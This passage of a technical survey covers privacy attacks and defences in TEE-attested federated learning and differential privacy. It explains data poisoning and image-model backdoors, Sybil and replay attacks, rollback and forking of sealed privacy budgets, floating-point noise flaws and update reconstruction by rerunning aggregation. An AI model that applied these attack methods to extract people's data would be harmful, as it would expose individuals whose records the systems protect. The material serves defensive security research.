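Measuring every setting isn't always practical. Google's phones upload their data before anybody knows how many uploads there will be, and the best training settings depend on that number. An English language model described by Daly and colleagues needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 to meet its target privacy loss of ρ = 0.232 over 5,000 rounds. That multiplier depended on the number of uploads that had arrived by then, which was 11.8 million.

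The training program can load information that the operator supplies at run time. Google calls this sideloading. The information is neither encrypted nor published, but the program is public, so auditors can read it and judge whether it uses the information safely. In one of the paper's examples, the program sideloads a description of the upload format.

An auditor would want to know what happens if the operator supplies the worst possible value. For a single release of a sum, suppose the program caps each contribution at C and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of z times C. If neighbouring datasets differ by one person's presence or absence, the privacy loss is

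ρ = 1/(2z²).

An operator who sets z to 0.1 gets a ρ of 50. Google's example policy would prevent this by limiting ρ to 0.58, since the program would reject any z below about 0.93. But the check is only useful if the program calculates ρ from the same z, cap and number of releases that it then uses.

Some settings can safely be left to the analyst because a bad value does not harm privacy. In Google's analytics system, the analyst chooses caps on what each phone may contribute. Eichner and colleagues say that these caps mainly affect accuracy, because the software uses them both to limit the data and to set the noise, so doubling all the caps doubles the noise.

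Other settings have to be specified in advance. In the same design, a program that needs to decrypt data signs its privacy-critical settings with a key rooted in its attestation. The key service checks both the code and these settings against the access policy, which can set limits instead of exact values. One example policy allows a differentially private sum with ε of at most 1 and δ of at most 10⁻¹⁵, and lets each stage of the processing read the data once.

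The starting model is also a run-time input. If training is differentially private, the privacy guarantee holds for any starting weights that don't depend on the clients' data, because the program caps the contributions and adds noise regardless of the model. Without differential privacy, the operator can choose weights that make it easier to reconstruct clients' data from their updates, as the outsider could in the three-hospital example.

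The file that holds the weights can also contain code. Trail of Bits noted that WhatsApp's language-model servers stored and loaded models as pickle files, a Python format that can contain instructions to execute on loading. If the weights in such a file are not measured, the service may run code that was not measured either. Trail of Bits rated this issue informational, its lowest grade. A format that holds only numbers avoids the problem, and a hash of the file in the attested configuration would let clients check which weights the service loaded. WhatsApp's service does something similar for the language model's prompts. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Cloudflare keeps a transparency log that contains hashes of the prompts and the TEE images.

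### Private functions that handle one user's data

A company may also want to keep part of the code secret, such as a query or a model's architecture. The system's guarantee rests on published source code, but Eichner and colleagues argue that this is possible as long as the secret part processes each user's data separately and the differentially private algorithm runs afterwards.

The argument follows from the definition of differential privacy. Let f be the secret function, x₁, …, xₙ the users' data and M the private algorithm. The system releases

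M(f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ)).

If one user's data changes, only one entry in the list that reaches M can change. The (ε, δ) bound on M covers any change to one entry, so it holds whatever f does. Even if f copied a user's most sensitive message into its output, M would still cap that output and add noise to the total.

The function must work on one user's data at a time, return one output for that user, and keep no state between users. It may also read material that is already differentially private, such as the current model.

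Suppose the first condition fails because a function receives the data of 1,000 users at once and returns 1,000 outputs. A hostile version can return the target's value 1,000 times, and M treats the copies as contributions from different people. If M adds noise with a standard deviation of one cap, the intended loss is ρ = 0.5. But the target's data can now move the sum by 1,000 caps. Because ρ grows with the square of this shift, the bound on the real loss rises to 500,000.

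A function that keeps state between runs can do the same thing without processing two users' data together. It stores the target's data and returns it again for every later user. The published code around the function therefore has to clear all state between runs, presumably including files and caches as well as ordinary variables.

Even when both conditions hold, keeping f secret prevents researchers from measuring how much it reveals to a realistic attacker. They can measure this when the code is fully published, and the amount is often much less than the formal bound allows. With a secret f, users have only the formal bound to rely on, and some bounds are loose. At the ε of about 6.2 that corresponds to Google's example limit, the bound allows one person's participation to make an outcome nearly 500 times as likely. The function might also leak data through its running time or memory use,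 which the argument doesn't cover.

### A verified client with bad data

When hospitals attest to one another, doubtful input can come from the clients' own administrators as well as from the operator. Suppose that hospital B adds a small mark to 200 scans of tumours and labels them healthy. Its TEE runs the agreed training code unchanged and sends a correctly computed update, but the shared model may then learn to classify any scan with the mark as healthy. Security researchers call this learned behaviour a backdoor, and they call the deliberate corruption of training data poisoning.

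Hospital B's attestation report would look the same if the hospital had trained honestly, because the report identifies the program, and the mislabelling happened before the program read any data. Such problems can also arise without malice. A hospital might save money by training on only part of the data it promised, or misconfigure a step that should have removed duplicate records.

#### Committing to a dataset

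The attestation report can at least tie a client to one dataset. *Parma* (2023) describes AMD's HOST_DATA field as holding 256 bits, enough for a single hash. The client therefore has to reduce its whole dataset to one hash, and a Merkle tree does this while still allowing quick checks of individual parts.

For a dataset split into four blocks, the client computes:

1. a hash of each block: h₁ = H(b₁), h₂ = H(b₂), h₃ = H(b₃), h₄ = H(b₄);
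2. a hash of each pair: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄);
3. the root: r = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

Changing one label in b₃ changes h₃, then h₃₄, then r. To check b₃ during training, the program hashes the block it has read, combines the result with the stored h₄ and h₁₂, and compares the outcome with r. It doesn't have to read the other blocks. With a million blocks, the check takes about 20 steps up the tree.

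Guo and colleagues built this into their prototype with dm-verity, a Linux component that checks each disk block as a program reads it. The root hash goes into the container policy as an environment variable. Unlike in the WhatsApp service, attestation covers this variable, because the report contains a hash of the policy. The client combines the root hash with a random number before revealing anything, because otherwise anyone who guessed the dataset could confirm the guess by hashing it. Small inputs, such as the training job's configuration, don't need a hash tree and can go directly into the report.

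The client can then connect to the aggregator only with the dataset it committed to, even after a restart, because both sides check each other's attestation on every connection. An attacker can no longer watch the shared model develop and adjust the poisoned data from round to round, so the attack has to work whatever data the other participants use.

Guo and colleagues consider this a significant limit on attackers. It probably matters most for attacks that need feedback. Hospital B's marked scans don't change during training, so B can commit to them on the first day and pass every check. The commitment would still let an auditor establish afterwards which dataset went into the model and hold B responsible for it.

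The prototype lost five percent of its training throughput to the TEEs and the dataset checks combined. Reading a disk from start to finish was up to 40% slower, because every block requires extra reads from the tree. Most training spends far more time on computation than on reading, so the slower reads had little effect on training throughput. These were early results on a small workload.

#### Proving something about the committed data

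A client can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove facts about its data without revealing the data. In *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), the members of a group agree on rules, and each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its contribution satisfies them. One possible rule sets a maximum for the model's error on the client's committed dataset.

Hospital B could pass that test too, because a model trained on mislabelled scans can have a low error on those same scans. George and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that the data is genuine or representative. They suggest that clients register their commitments when they join, and mention digital signatures as one way to establish where data came from. If a laboratory signed each result when it produced it, hospital B could not invent results or alter them later, but the signature would not reveal a mistake the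 laboratory had made before signing.

### Checking the training while it runs

The measurement describes the program at launch, but an attacker can exploit a flaw in the program later. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose Sentinel, a system that records what the program does during training. They had military and other remote devices in mind, where an attacker may take over a client's software in the field.

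Sentinel adds instructions to the training code that report the code's progress to a recorder inside ARM TrustZone, a TEE found in many phones and small devices. The recorder logs the program's control flow (its jumps, calls and returns) and how it handles critical variables. The learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset must stay read-only, while the weights, gradients and loss may change only through the proper training steps.

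At the end of a round, the TEE signs

H(control flow, variable use, update, challenge),

where the challenge is a fresh number from the server that prevents a client from reusing an old report. The server compares the log with the expected behaviour and discards the update if they differ.

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that redirected the program to a malicious optimiser, and attacks that left the control flow unchanged but replaced the update with a harmful one. Some attacks aimed to insert a backdoor and others to ruin the model's accuracy. The simulations used 100 clients and two standard image datasets. On one dataset, CIFAR-10, with unevenly distributed data, the backdoor inserted by the malicious optimiser worked on 38.5% of images containing its trigger under plain averaging, and on 28.3% under FLTrust, a defence that looks for suspicious updates. With Sentinel, every backdoor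 in the tests had a success rate of zero.

A result of exactly zero is not very surprising, because each attack changed something that Sentinel records, and the server rejects every update with a bad record. The accuracy results are harder to interpret. The paper reports that Sentinel did best under the attacks meant to ruin the model, but its figures contain exceptions. For example, one defence scored 88.5% on CIFAR-10 where the others scored between about 59% and 69%, though the 88.5% may well be an error.

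On a Raspberry Pi, Sentinel's recording made training 8.7% to 20% slower and increased memory use by less than 1%. Verifying a report took about 2 to 6 milliseconds. The paper also describes Sentinel as a defence against data poisoning, but its tests did not include a client whose files were already poisoned. Such a client would load the poisoned records, keep them read-only and produce a log that showed nothing wrong.

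#### VerifiableFL's signed records

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024; last revised February 2026) is a later paper from the group that worked on the dataset commitments, and it takes a different approach. It divides training into separate tasks, which might include cleaning the data, training, adding noise, and combining the updates. Each task produces a signed record containing hashes of its inputs, code and outputs.

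An auditor links the records wherever the output of one task matches the input of another. The following simplified records, with invented hashes, come from one client:

```
clean    in: raw data 7c..               out: dataset e4..
train 1  in: dataset e4.., model 05..    out: update 9a..
train 2  in: dataset b8.., model 31..    out: update 6f..
```

In the second round, the client trained on dataset b8, which the cleaning task never produced. The auditor can see this without access to either dataset. The same method reveals a client that did not add the noise, or an aggregator that left out a client's update or sent different models to different clients.

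Each task runs in an exclave, the researchers' term for an execution environment that protects the integrity of code and data but doesn't keep anything secret. In an ordinary TEE, an attacker who steals the key to an attested connection can pose as the verified program. An exclave holds no such key, and a separate security processor signs the records, so an attacker who reads all of the exclave's memory still can't forge one.

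The drawback is that a client's administrators can read everything inside the TEE, including the model. A company that uses client-side TEEs to protect a valuable model from its partners would lose that protection.

Real exclaves require firmware changes that only AMD can make, so the prototype imitates them on existing AMD processors, with somewhat weaker security. In tests with four clients, training throughput fell by less than 12%, compared with up to 7% for ordinary confidential virtual machines. Sequential reads from the protected disk were 62% slower. Checking synthetic records for 100 clients over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds.

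VerifiableFL detects deviations at audit but doesn't prevent them. Guo and colleagues define a record as proof that at least one execution of the code turned particular inputs into particular outputs. So a client could apparently run a randomized task several times, submit the result it prefers and withhold the other records.

The system is explicitly not meant to detect poison that was in the dataset before training began. It can prove that a client ran an agreed cleaning step, which is useful if the step is effective. In the paper's example, a small classifier removed toxic text from each client's data in 257 seconds, adding about 2% to the training time. That classifier is not designed to remove false statements that are politely worded.

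The three approaches differ in what they catch:

| Problem | TEE with dataset commitment | Sentinel | VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad records from the start | no | no | only if an agreed cleaning step removes them |
| Records changed between rounds | blocks it | not tested; protects data once loaded | detects it at audit |
| Update replaced after training | blocks it | rejects the update | detects it at audit |
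| Training code hijacked through a flaw | no | rejects the update | no |

The last row reflects how each system identifies code. Commitments and VerifiableFL both use a hash of the program as loaded, and that hash stays the same when an attacker exploits a bug in the program.

None of them would catch hospital B. Defences that compare updates with one another might, but they can wrongly flag a hospital with unusual patients as an attacker. Checking the source of the data, or testing the finished model on scans the consortium trusts, seems more promising for a small group that can do the work.

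### Who takes part in the sum

Even if every setting is right and every real record is true, the operator may still choose whose data goes into a computation. This is what makes the Sybil attack on a sum possible. If the verified program requires at least 1,000 users, the operator supplies Alice's upload and 999 Sybils that each report zero:

7 + 0 + 0 + … + 0 = 7.

The honest program has published Alice's number. Raising the minimum to a million users doesn't help, because fake users cost almost nothing.

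Central differential privacy, in which the verified program adds the noise, does protect Alice. Suppose the program caps each number at 10 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 to the total. The operator now sees 7 plus noise, which might be 31 or −12. If the operator knew that Alice's number was either 0 or 10, and thought both equally likely, the best guess would be right about 60% of the time. The same noise hardly affects a total over many real users. If 1,000 real users average 5, the total is 5,000 and the typical error is 20, or 0.4%.

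How well the noise protects Alice depends on who adds it. In some systems each client adds a small share, and the shares together give the required amount. For a total standard deviation of 20 among 1,000 clients, each share has a standard deviation of 20/√1000, or about 0.63. The Sybils add no noise, so only Alice's own share hides her 7. Eichner and colleagues say that a user has to be able to verify that the analysis is differentially private even if everyone else is fake. An access policy that requires 1,000 participants does not make this possible.

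Copies of Alice's upload would also defeat the central noise. If the operator could submit it 1,000 times under different names, the total would be about 7,000, and dividing by 1,000 would reveal her number to within a few hundredths. The program therefore has to reject duplicates. In Google's design, the key service also gives each authorisation a unique number so that nobody can replay one to process the same data twice. A person with two phones can still upload twice, because Google's guarantee applies to each device. Those two uploads can have twice the intended influence, which makes the corresponding ρ up to four times as large.

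Hospitals can keep out Sybils by listing the members in the aggregator's attested policy. But B and C can still collude and subtract their own numbers from the total to find A's, so A needs the noise even when it knows every participant.

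## Mistakes in the verified code and in the policy that admits it

Noise protects hospital A only if the aggregator's program adds enough of it, and a measurement can't show whether it does. A program that omits the noise also has a hash, and clients will accept that hash if it is on their list. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". They were writing about servers that relay requests to language models, but the point applies to any attested program. Tandon of Google makes a similar distinction in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, which credits TEEs, open source and reproducible builds with proving the identity of the important components and lists differential privacy as a separate pillar.

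Privacy bugs are also hard to notice. A program that adds too little noise doesn't crash, and the model it trains is usually a bit more accurate than it would be with enough noise, so nobody has a reason to complain.

### A short program that leaks

In an appendix, Daly and colleagues give a short program that shows how training code uses their interface. It is not the mechanism Google uses to train Gboard's models, but it is a useful exercise because readers can work out its privacy by hand.

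In each round the program picks some clients at random, adds their numbers to a running sum, and releases the sum with noise:

```
noised_sum = cumulative_sum + random.randint(-10, 10)
```

The noise is one of the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10, all equally likely. Suppose the sum is 100 without Alice and 101 with her. The released value then lies between 90 and 110 without her, and between 91 and 111 with her. The 20 values from 91 to 110 can occur in both cases with the same probability. But 90 can occur only if Alice is absent:

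Pr[90 without Alice] = 1/21, Pr[90 with Alice] = 0.

No value of ε helps, because e^ε times zero is zero. δ must therefore cover the whole difference, which is 1/21, or about 0.048, for a single release. Anyone who knows the rest of the sum can tell for certain from about one release in 21 whether Alice took part. By comparison, the example policy for Google's analytics system allows a δ of at most 10⁻¹⁵.

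The program also doesn't cap what a client can add. If Alice changes the sum by k, then δ is k/21, and at k = 21 the two ranges no longer overlap, so one release is enough to tell the two cases apart with certainty. Even a change of 1 becomes easier to detect over time, because Alice's number stays in the running sum while every round draws new noise. The chance that n such releases all fall in the overlap is (20/21)ⁿ, which drops below one half at the fifteenth release.

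Another weakness is that the example program generates its noise with Python's standard `random` module, whose generator, the Mersenne Twister, is not meant for security. Anyone who sees enough of its output can work out its 19,937-bit internal state and predict the rest. The program picks its clients with the same generator, and the operator can see which uploads each round uses. Drawing 6,500 uploads in order from 11.8 million, the sizes in one of Google's production runs, would reveal about 150,000 bits. The operator could probably recover the state from one such round, compute the noise and subtract it.

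According to *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms* (2026), analysts of the US Census Bureau's system warned that the privacy loss "may be larger than claimed" with pseudo-random generators.

To repair the example, a developer would cap each client's total contribution, draw the noise from a distribution that gives every whole number some probability, and use a cryptographic generator. Google's production programs use a more elaborate algorithm, MF-DP-FTRL, which gives a reviewer more to check. It correlates the noise between rounds to keep the model more accurate at the same privacy loss. The English model's run used 11.8 million uploads to fill 32.5 million places, 6,500 in each of 5,000 rounds. The accounting assumed that each device took part at most three times, with at least 1,822 rounds between turns. If a scheduling bug let a device take part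 a fourth time, the computed ρ would be too low, and the program's check of ρ against the limit could pass when it should fail.

### Floating-point noise

Code that looks correct can have the same flaw as the example, in that it can produce an output that is possible for only one of two neighbouring datasets. The textbook Laplace mechanism adds a random real number to the true answer. A computer can't draw a real number, so it picks a fraction from a finite grid, takes a logarithm and rounds the result. As a result, some noise values never occur.

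A very crude noise generator might produce only −1.1, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 1.1. If the true answer is 0, the released value is one of those five numbers. If the true answer is 1, it is −0.1, 0.6, 1, 1.4 or 2.1. The two lists have no number in common, so every released value reveals the true answer. Real generators can produce far more values and the lists mostly overlap, but some released values are still possible under only one of the two answers.

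In 2012, Ilya Mironov turned this into an attack that worked against all four general-purpose privacy libraries he evaluated (Susag and Hsu, 2026, *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*). Later researchers extended such attacks to other kinds of noise. *GPM* (Sun and He, 2025) cites one that used only the output to pick the right dataset out of a neighbouring pair more than 92% of the time, on algorithms that included a standard method for private training. Several major libraries then released patches.

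Apple has said since 2016 that differential privacy protects the usage data its devices report, but it has not published the code. Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, reverse-engineered the software in two versions of macOS and ran it. Five of the nine mechanisms they audited violated differential privacy, including every one that relied on floating-point noise. The faulty mechanisms handled 87% of the data collection in macOS Sonoma and 68% in Sequoia. The researchers also found publicly leaked iPhone logs and decoded web domains and emoji from them.

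Apple's code adds its noise on the device, not in an attested server, but if Apple had attested those programs, every measurement would have matched.

Developers can avoid the gaps by using whole-number noise, or by rounding every result to a coarse grid that is the same for all datasets. But *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) lists an attack that exploited the running time of one whole-number noise sampler.

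### Sensitivity errors and other plain bugs

Most privacy bugs are less subtle than rounding errors. A program decides how much noise to add based on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the result. If the program underestimates the sensitivity, it adds too little noise, however good its noise generator is.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such mistakes. The tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every noise-adding step. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and replays the recorded outputs, so any remaining difference between the runs must come from the data.

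In the paper's example, a program counts its records, doubles the count and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. With three records the value before noise is 6, and with four it is 8. The difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity of 1, so the tool reports an error and names the step. It also reports an error if the program takes a different path through its code, because the path can reveal something about the data.

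The researchers audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. Many of these libraries make synthetic data, while Opacus trains neural networks. Some of the mistakes are very simple:

| Software | Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | limits outliers in a copy of the data, then computes on the original | one outlier can change the result by any amount |
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | sets the noise from a feature's lower bound and ignores the upper bound | the noise can be zero |
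| Synthcity | multiplies the noise by a difference between two settings | no noise when the settings are equal |
| MOSTLY AI | runs two steps that each cost ε, but counts one | the real cost can be 2ε |
| Opacus | computes a training parameter from the exact number of records | can reveal whether a small dataset includes someone |

In another library, Private-PGM, the tool found an algorithm whose sensitivity was set below the true value of 4. The original research code had the right value. Somebody seems to have introduced the error when moving the algorithm to the new package, so a careful review of the original would not have helped users of the later version.

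Many of the libraries mishandled unusual inputs. Programs often cap a value with a test such as "if x is greater than C, replace it with C". Computers have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for which every such comparison is false, so NaN passes the cap unchanged. Adding it to a sum makes the sum NaN, and the output reveals that somebody's record contained one. In federated learning, a hostile client could submit NaN on purpose and ruin the round. Of the libraries that Cebere and colleagues tested this way, only Google's handled unusual inputs correctly every time.

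The researchers stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the total may be higher than thirteen. They found no violations in several other implementations, including JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and the parts of OpenDP they tested, but a clean result covers only the datasets and code paths tested. The tool also can't easily test programs that run across many machines, such as Google's training programs.

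### Accounting for the wrong kind of sampling

A program can add exactly the noise its developers intended and still report the wrong privacy loss. DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks privately, caps each example's gradient and adds noise to every batch. If an attacker doesn't know which batches contain Alice's record, choosing the batches at random gives her extra protection. The privacy accounting includes this protection, so the program needs less noise for the same ε.

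The size of the credit depends on how the program picks the batches. Under Poisson sampling, each record enters each batch independently with some probability q. Under shuffling, the program puts the records in random order and splits them into equal batches. Shuffling is faster, but Poisson sampling is easier to analyse. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes a common practice of training with shuffling and reporting the ε for Poisson sampling, and shows that the two methods' ε values can differ substantially.

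For example, suppose there are 100 batches and q = 1/100. Under Poisson sampling, the chance that Alice's record is in none of the batches is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Under shuffling it is zero, because every record is in exactly one batch. If the noise is so weak that an attacker always notices Alice's record when it is in a batch, the attacker detects it about 63% of the time under Poisson sampling and every time under shuffling. With more noise the gap is smaller, but a developer can't assume it is negligible.

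*Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) notes that Opacus offers Poisson sampling, but that it works well only when the program can quickly read any record. Shuffling remains common, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) focuses on it because it reflects how DP-SGD is implemented in practice.

Google's system avoids this error by not counting sampling toward its privacy guarantee, since the operator can see what was sampled. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding the sample in future, for example with a shuffle that outsiders can verify. The privacy analysis would then have to match that shuffle.

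### The policy as code

An attestation policy or access policy determines what may be done with the data, so a mistake in it can do as much harm as a bug in the program. Google's example access policy sets a limit of ρ = 0.58. If its author had typed 5.8, the permitted ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ would rise from about 6.2 to about 24, by the conversion used earlier. The policy would still go into the transparency log, phones would accept it, and every attestation check would pass.

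A limit can also be looser than the training needs. The English model's target was ρ = 0.232, which corresponds to an ε of about 3.8. Under a policy with the example's limit, the operator could have used two and a half times that ρ. Clients can rely only on the limit in the policy they accepted, even if the company later reports a much smaller privacy loss.

Apple's use of differential privacy shows the risk of settings that outsiders cannot see. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) warned that Apple could weaken the privacy guarantee without anyone knowing, for example by raising the permitted privacy loss per report. Chourasia and colleagues have since found configurations in which Apple's software adds no noise on the device before it sends data for aggregation. Anyone with access to the logs of those reports could read the individual records.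 A public log of policies would at least have made such settings visible.

#### Old versions that stay on the list

A policy that accepts several measurements is only as secure as the least secure program it accepts. Suppose a consortium accepts both the current and the previous release of its aggregator so that training doesn't stop during an update, and somebody then discovers that the previous release leaks data. Until the hospitals remove the old release's measurement from the policy, a malicious operator can run that release and its attestation report will still be accepted.

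*Why Should I Trust Your Code?* suggests two ways to retire old versions. Each approval can expire unless its issuer renews it. Alternatively, the log's operator can issue a dated receipt showing that a version was still the latest at that time. A client that requires a receipt from the past day won't accept a version for much more than a day after it is replaced.

Correcting a mistake is harder when the data arrives before the training starts. Google's phones bind the access policy to each upload, so it seems that nobody can replace the policy later, even with a stricter one. If a reviewer finds a bug in the program after millions of phones have uploaded data, a dishonest operator could still run the program until the decryption keys expire, unless the key service can block it. Short-lived keys limit the damage but leave less time for training.

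Even a correct minimum firmware version doesn't help if the client checks it against a number that an attacker can falsify. Before launch, WhatsApp's Private Inference compared the firmware's patch level with a minimum, but took the patch level from the attestation report. Trail of Bits pointed out that an attacker who had compromised old firmware could make it report a newer number. AMD also writes the patch level into the certificate for the chip's signing key, where compromised firmware can't change it. Meta's client now uses that value.

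The same client also accepted reports that contained nothing specific to the connection. An attacker who broke into a TEE once and copied its report and keys could have posed as that TEE indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random value from the client in each report. Both mistakes were in the software that checks the attestation, so that software is also part of the trusted computing base.

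#### A provider that approves its own code

The company that runs a service usually also writes the code, builds it and signs the statement that it is acceptable. The signature proves who approved a program, but it adds little assurance if clients are worried about the company itself. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe a provider, perhaps under government pressure, that sends one user to a version that secretly copies messages. The provider signs this version and calls it a security update. The user sees nothing unusual because the service gives the same answers as before.

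A transparency log would make this version public, and an auditor who found it could prove who signed it. This deters a company that cares about its reputation, but the auditor may find the version only after the data has leaked.

Requiring an independent signature before release is stronger, but Google's design makes this optional. A consortium could also require signatures from two out of three auditors, so that one dishonest auditor could not approve a release alone and one unavailable auditor could not block it. But auditors who make the same assumption will miss the same bug. All four libraries that Mironov tested had the floating-point flaw, although different people had written them.

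The approval has to cover everything that could affect the result. In *Transparency has value*, a 2025 personal blog post, deeglaze says that every cloud provider puts its own firmware into customers' confidential virtual machines, and argues that providers should either publish the source or let customers supply their own firmware. Otherwise, an outside auditor can approve the application but has to take the firmware on trust.

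### Who reads the code

In principle, a client who trusts nobody could download all the source code, review it, build it and compare the hash. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call this impossible in practice, because reviewers still find critical flaws in software many years after its release and cloud services often change every week. They expect only a few organisations to carry out audits and everyone else to rely on the results.

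The reviews of WhatsApp's service give an idea of how much work an audit takes. On top of Trail of Bits' twelve weeks, NCC Group spent 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. Both found serious problems, even though Meta had commissioned them. Few services will get this much attention, and certainly not for every weekly update. Daly and colleagues explain what outside auditors can inspect in Google's system, but they don't report that any have done so.

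Outside review also depends on reproducible builds, which are hard to achieve for a whole virtual machine. Trail of Bits listed the lack of reproducible images as one of its findings on WhatsApp, and in April 2026 still described full reproducibility as a challenge.

For companies that won't publish their source code, *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running the audit inside a TEE and tying the result to a hash of the source. Clients then learn which checks the hidden code passed, but they still depend on how good those checks are.

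A smaller trusted program is easier to review. Xie and colleagues reduced the part of their relay that handles users' data to 851 lines. They then planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two ordinary AI coding agents to find them. One agent found eight and the other all ten. Automated review like this could make it practical to check every new version in a log. But this was a small pilot on a program that only forwards messages. A training program also depends on numerical libraries, and the reviewer has to know what the privacy proof requires of those libraries. Developers can reduce the review work by using a library such as OpenDP, which tracks sensitivity automatically, but they may have to rewrite much of their existing code.

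Formal verification would give the most certainty. Susag and Hsu's tool calculates the exact probability of every output, including the effects of rounding. It found a violation in the textbook Laplace mechanism with each of three versions of the logarithm, and proved that Mironov's replacement, which rounds to a fixed grid, met its privacy bound in all nine tests. However, every test compared the same two true answers, 0 and 1, and used 16-bit numbers, for which the usual method draws from 2,048 possible random fractions. With the 64-bit numbers common in ordinary software, it draws from 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion. The proofs also cover only one noise-adding step, while a training run has thousands and also needs a correct schedule and correct accounting.

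A noise generator with a deliberate backdoor can pass tests that look only at its outputs. Sun and He designed one whose noise looks like ordinary Gaussian noise but lies in thin layers, stacked along a secret direction in a high-dimensional space. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find the layers without knowing the direction. Someone who knows it can guess which of two datasets produced a released result by checking which would put the result on a layer, and with suitable settings the guess is almost always right. Sun and He conclude that closed-source privacy software isn't safe even if it passes such tests. If the source is published, a reviewer might notice that the generator isn't the standard one.

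For a group of hospitals, the most practical combination is probably a widely reviewed privacy library, a short training program on top of it, and a test like Cebere and colleagues' before each release. The hospitals also need someone with the authority to act on what reviewers find. A user had reported a problem similar to the one in Opacus more than two years before the audit, and the developers still hadn't fixed it.

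## Restarting and repeating verified code

A training program can be free of bugs and still leak data if the operator runs it more often than its privacy proof assumed. Attestation doesn't reveal the extra runs, because the measurement is the same every time the program starts. If the program reads saved data from a disk, the attestation report also doesn't show whether that data is current.

Suppose a program counts the patients with some diagnosis in the hospitals' records, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 and releases the result. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so a single release hides each patient well. But the operator runs the program 100 times on the same records and averages the results. The true count stays the same while the noise varies, so the standard deviation of the average is

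10/√100 = 1.

The remaining noise is about as large as one patient's contribution. One release satisfies zCDP with ρ = 1/(2 × 10²) = 0.005, and 100 releases together satisfy it with ρ = 0.5.

Privacy loss adds up across training runs in the same way. Daly and colleagues report ρ = 0.215 for an English keyboard model they tested on users. Ten runs on the same data at a similar ρ of 0.2 total 2.0, which raises ε from about 3.5 to about 12.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The total is the same when an honest operator retrains a model ten times to find the best settings. Daly and colleagues suggest moving this search into the training program, which could then include it in the privacy accounting.

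### Restoring an old state

A program could guard against repeated runs by tracking its own privacy budget. *MammothDP* (2026) gives two conditions for differential privacy in a TEE: every output must come from a differentially private computation, and the TEE must have correctly checked that enough budget remained. The second condition requires a record of the budget that survives restarts, but a TEE loses its memory when it stops.

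Programs therefore seal their state. The processor derives an encryption key specific to the program, which uses it to encrypt the remaining budget and store it on an ordinary disk. The operator can't read or alter the file, but can keep old copies of it. This makes a rollback attack possible:

1. The program loads a sealed file that records a full budget of 10.
2. It answers queries until the budget runs out, and saves a new sealed file after each one.
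3. The operator kills the program and starts it again.
4. The program asks for its budget file, and the operator supplies the original one. The file decrypts correctly, so the program starts again with a budget of 10.

In *Elephants Do Not Forget*, Jin, Chuengsatiansup and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack on an Intel SGX processor. They averaged out the noise by resetting the budget and repeating each query. Newer hardware has the same weakness. *Chimera* (2026) lists Intel TDX and AMD SEV among the TEEs that still lack state continuity, the guarantee that an interrupted program resumes in the state it was in when it stopped.

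### Running several copies and reusing uploads

An operator can get a second budget without an old file by starting two copies of the program from the same state. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) describes a program f that updates its state s with every input. Normally it processes input i₁ first, which gives the state s₁ = f(s₀, i₁), and then processes i₂ starting from s₁. In a fork, the operator starts two copies from s₀ and gives i₁ to one and i₂ to the other, so neither copy's state reflects the other's work. If s₀ contains a full budget, 20 copies give the operator 20 full budgets.

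*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) cites a known result that clients on a network without guaranteed delivery times can't detect rollbacks or forks unless they communicate directly with each other. Three hospitals could do this after every round, which millions of phones can't.

The operator can also replay an upload by submitting the same ciphertext more than once. The privacy loss depends on whether the copies go into separate runs or the same one. If Alice's upload goes into ten separate runs, each with a privacy loss of ρ = 0.2, the total is 2.0. If a single run counts the ten copies as ten different people, the total is 0.2 × 10² = 20.

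### Running with and without one client

Two runs can be enough to expose one client if the program adds no noise. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, describe the attack for a program that averages updates inside a TEE. The operator lets the program average the updates of all k clients and records the result G₁. It then rolls the program back to the point before the averaging, withholds one client's update and records the new average G₂. With equal weights, the missing update is

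k·G₁ − (k − 1)·G₂.

Suppose the program correctly calculates the three hospitals' average change to some parameter as 0.020, and the average without hospital A as 0.024. Then A's update was 3 × 0.020 − 2 × 0.024 = 0.012.

Wu and colleagues also attack Krum, an averaging rule designed to resist malicious clients. Krum picks the update closest to the others and discards the rest, so its output is one client's complete update. The operator identifies that client by rerunning the program, leaving out a different client each time, until the output changes. It then permanently removes that client and repeats the procedure to get the next update. Wu and colleagues give a factorial upper bound on the number of trials, but the trials at each stage add instead of multiplying, so 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 trials with a client removed should be enough for 50 clients.

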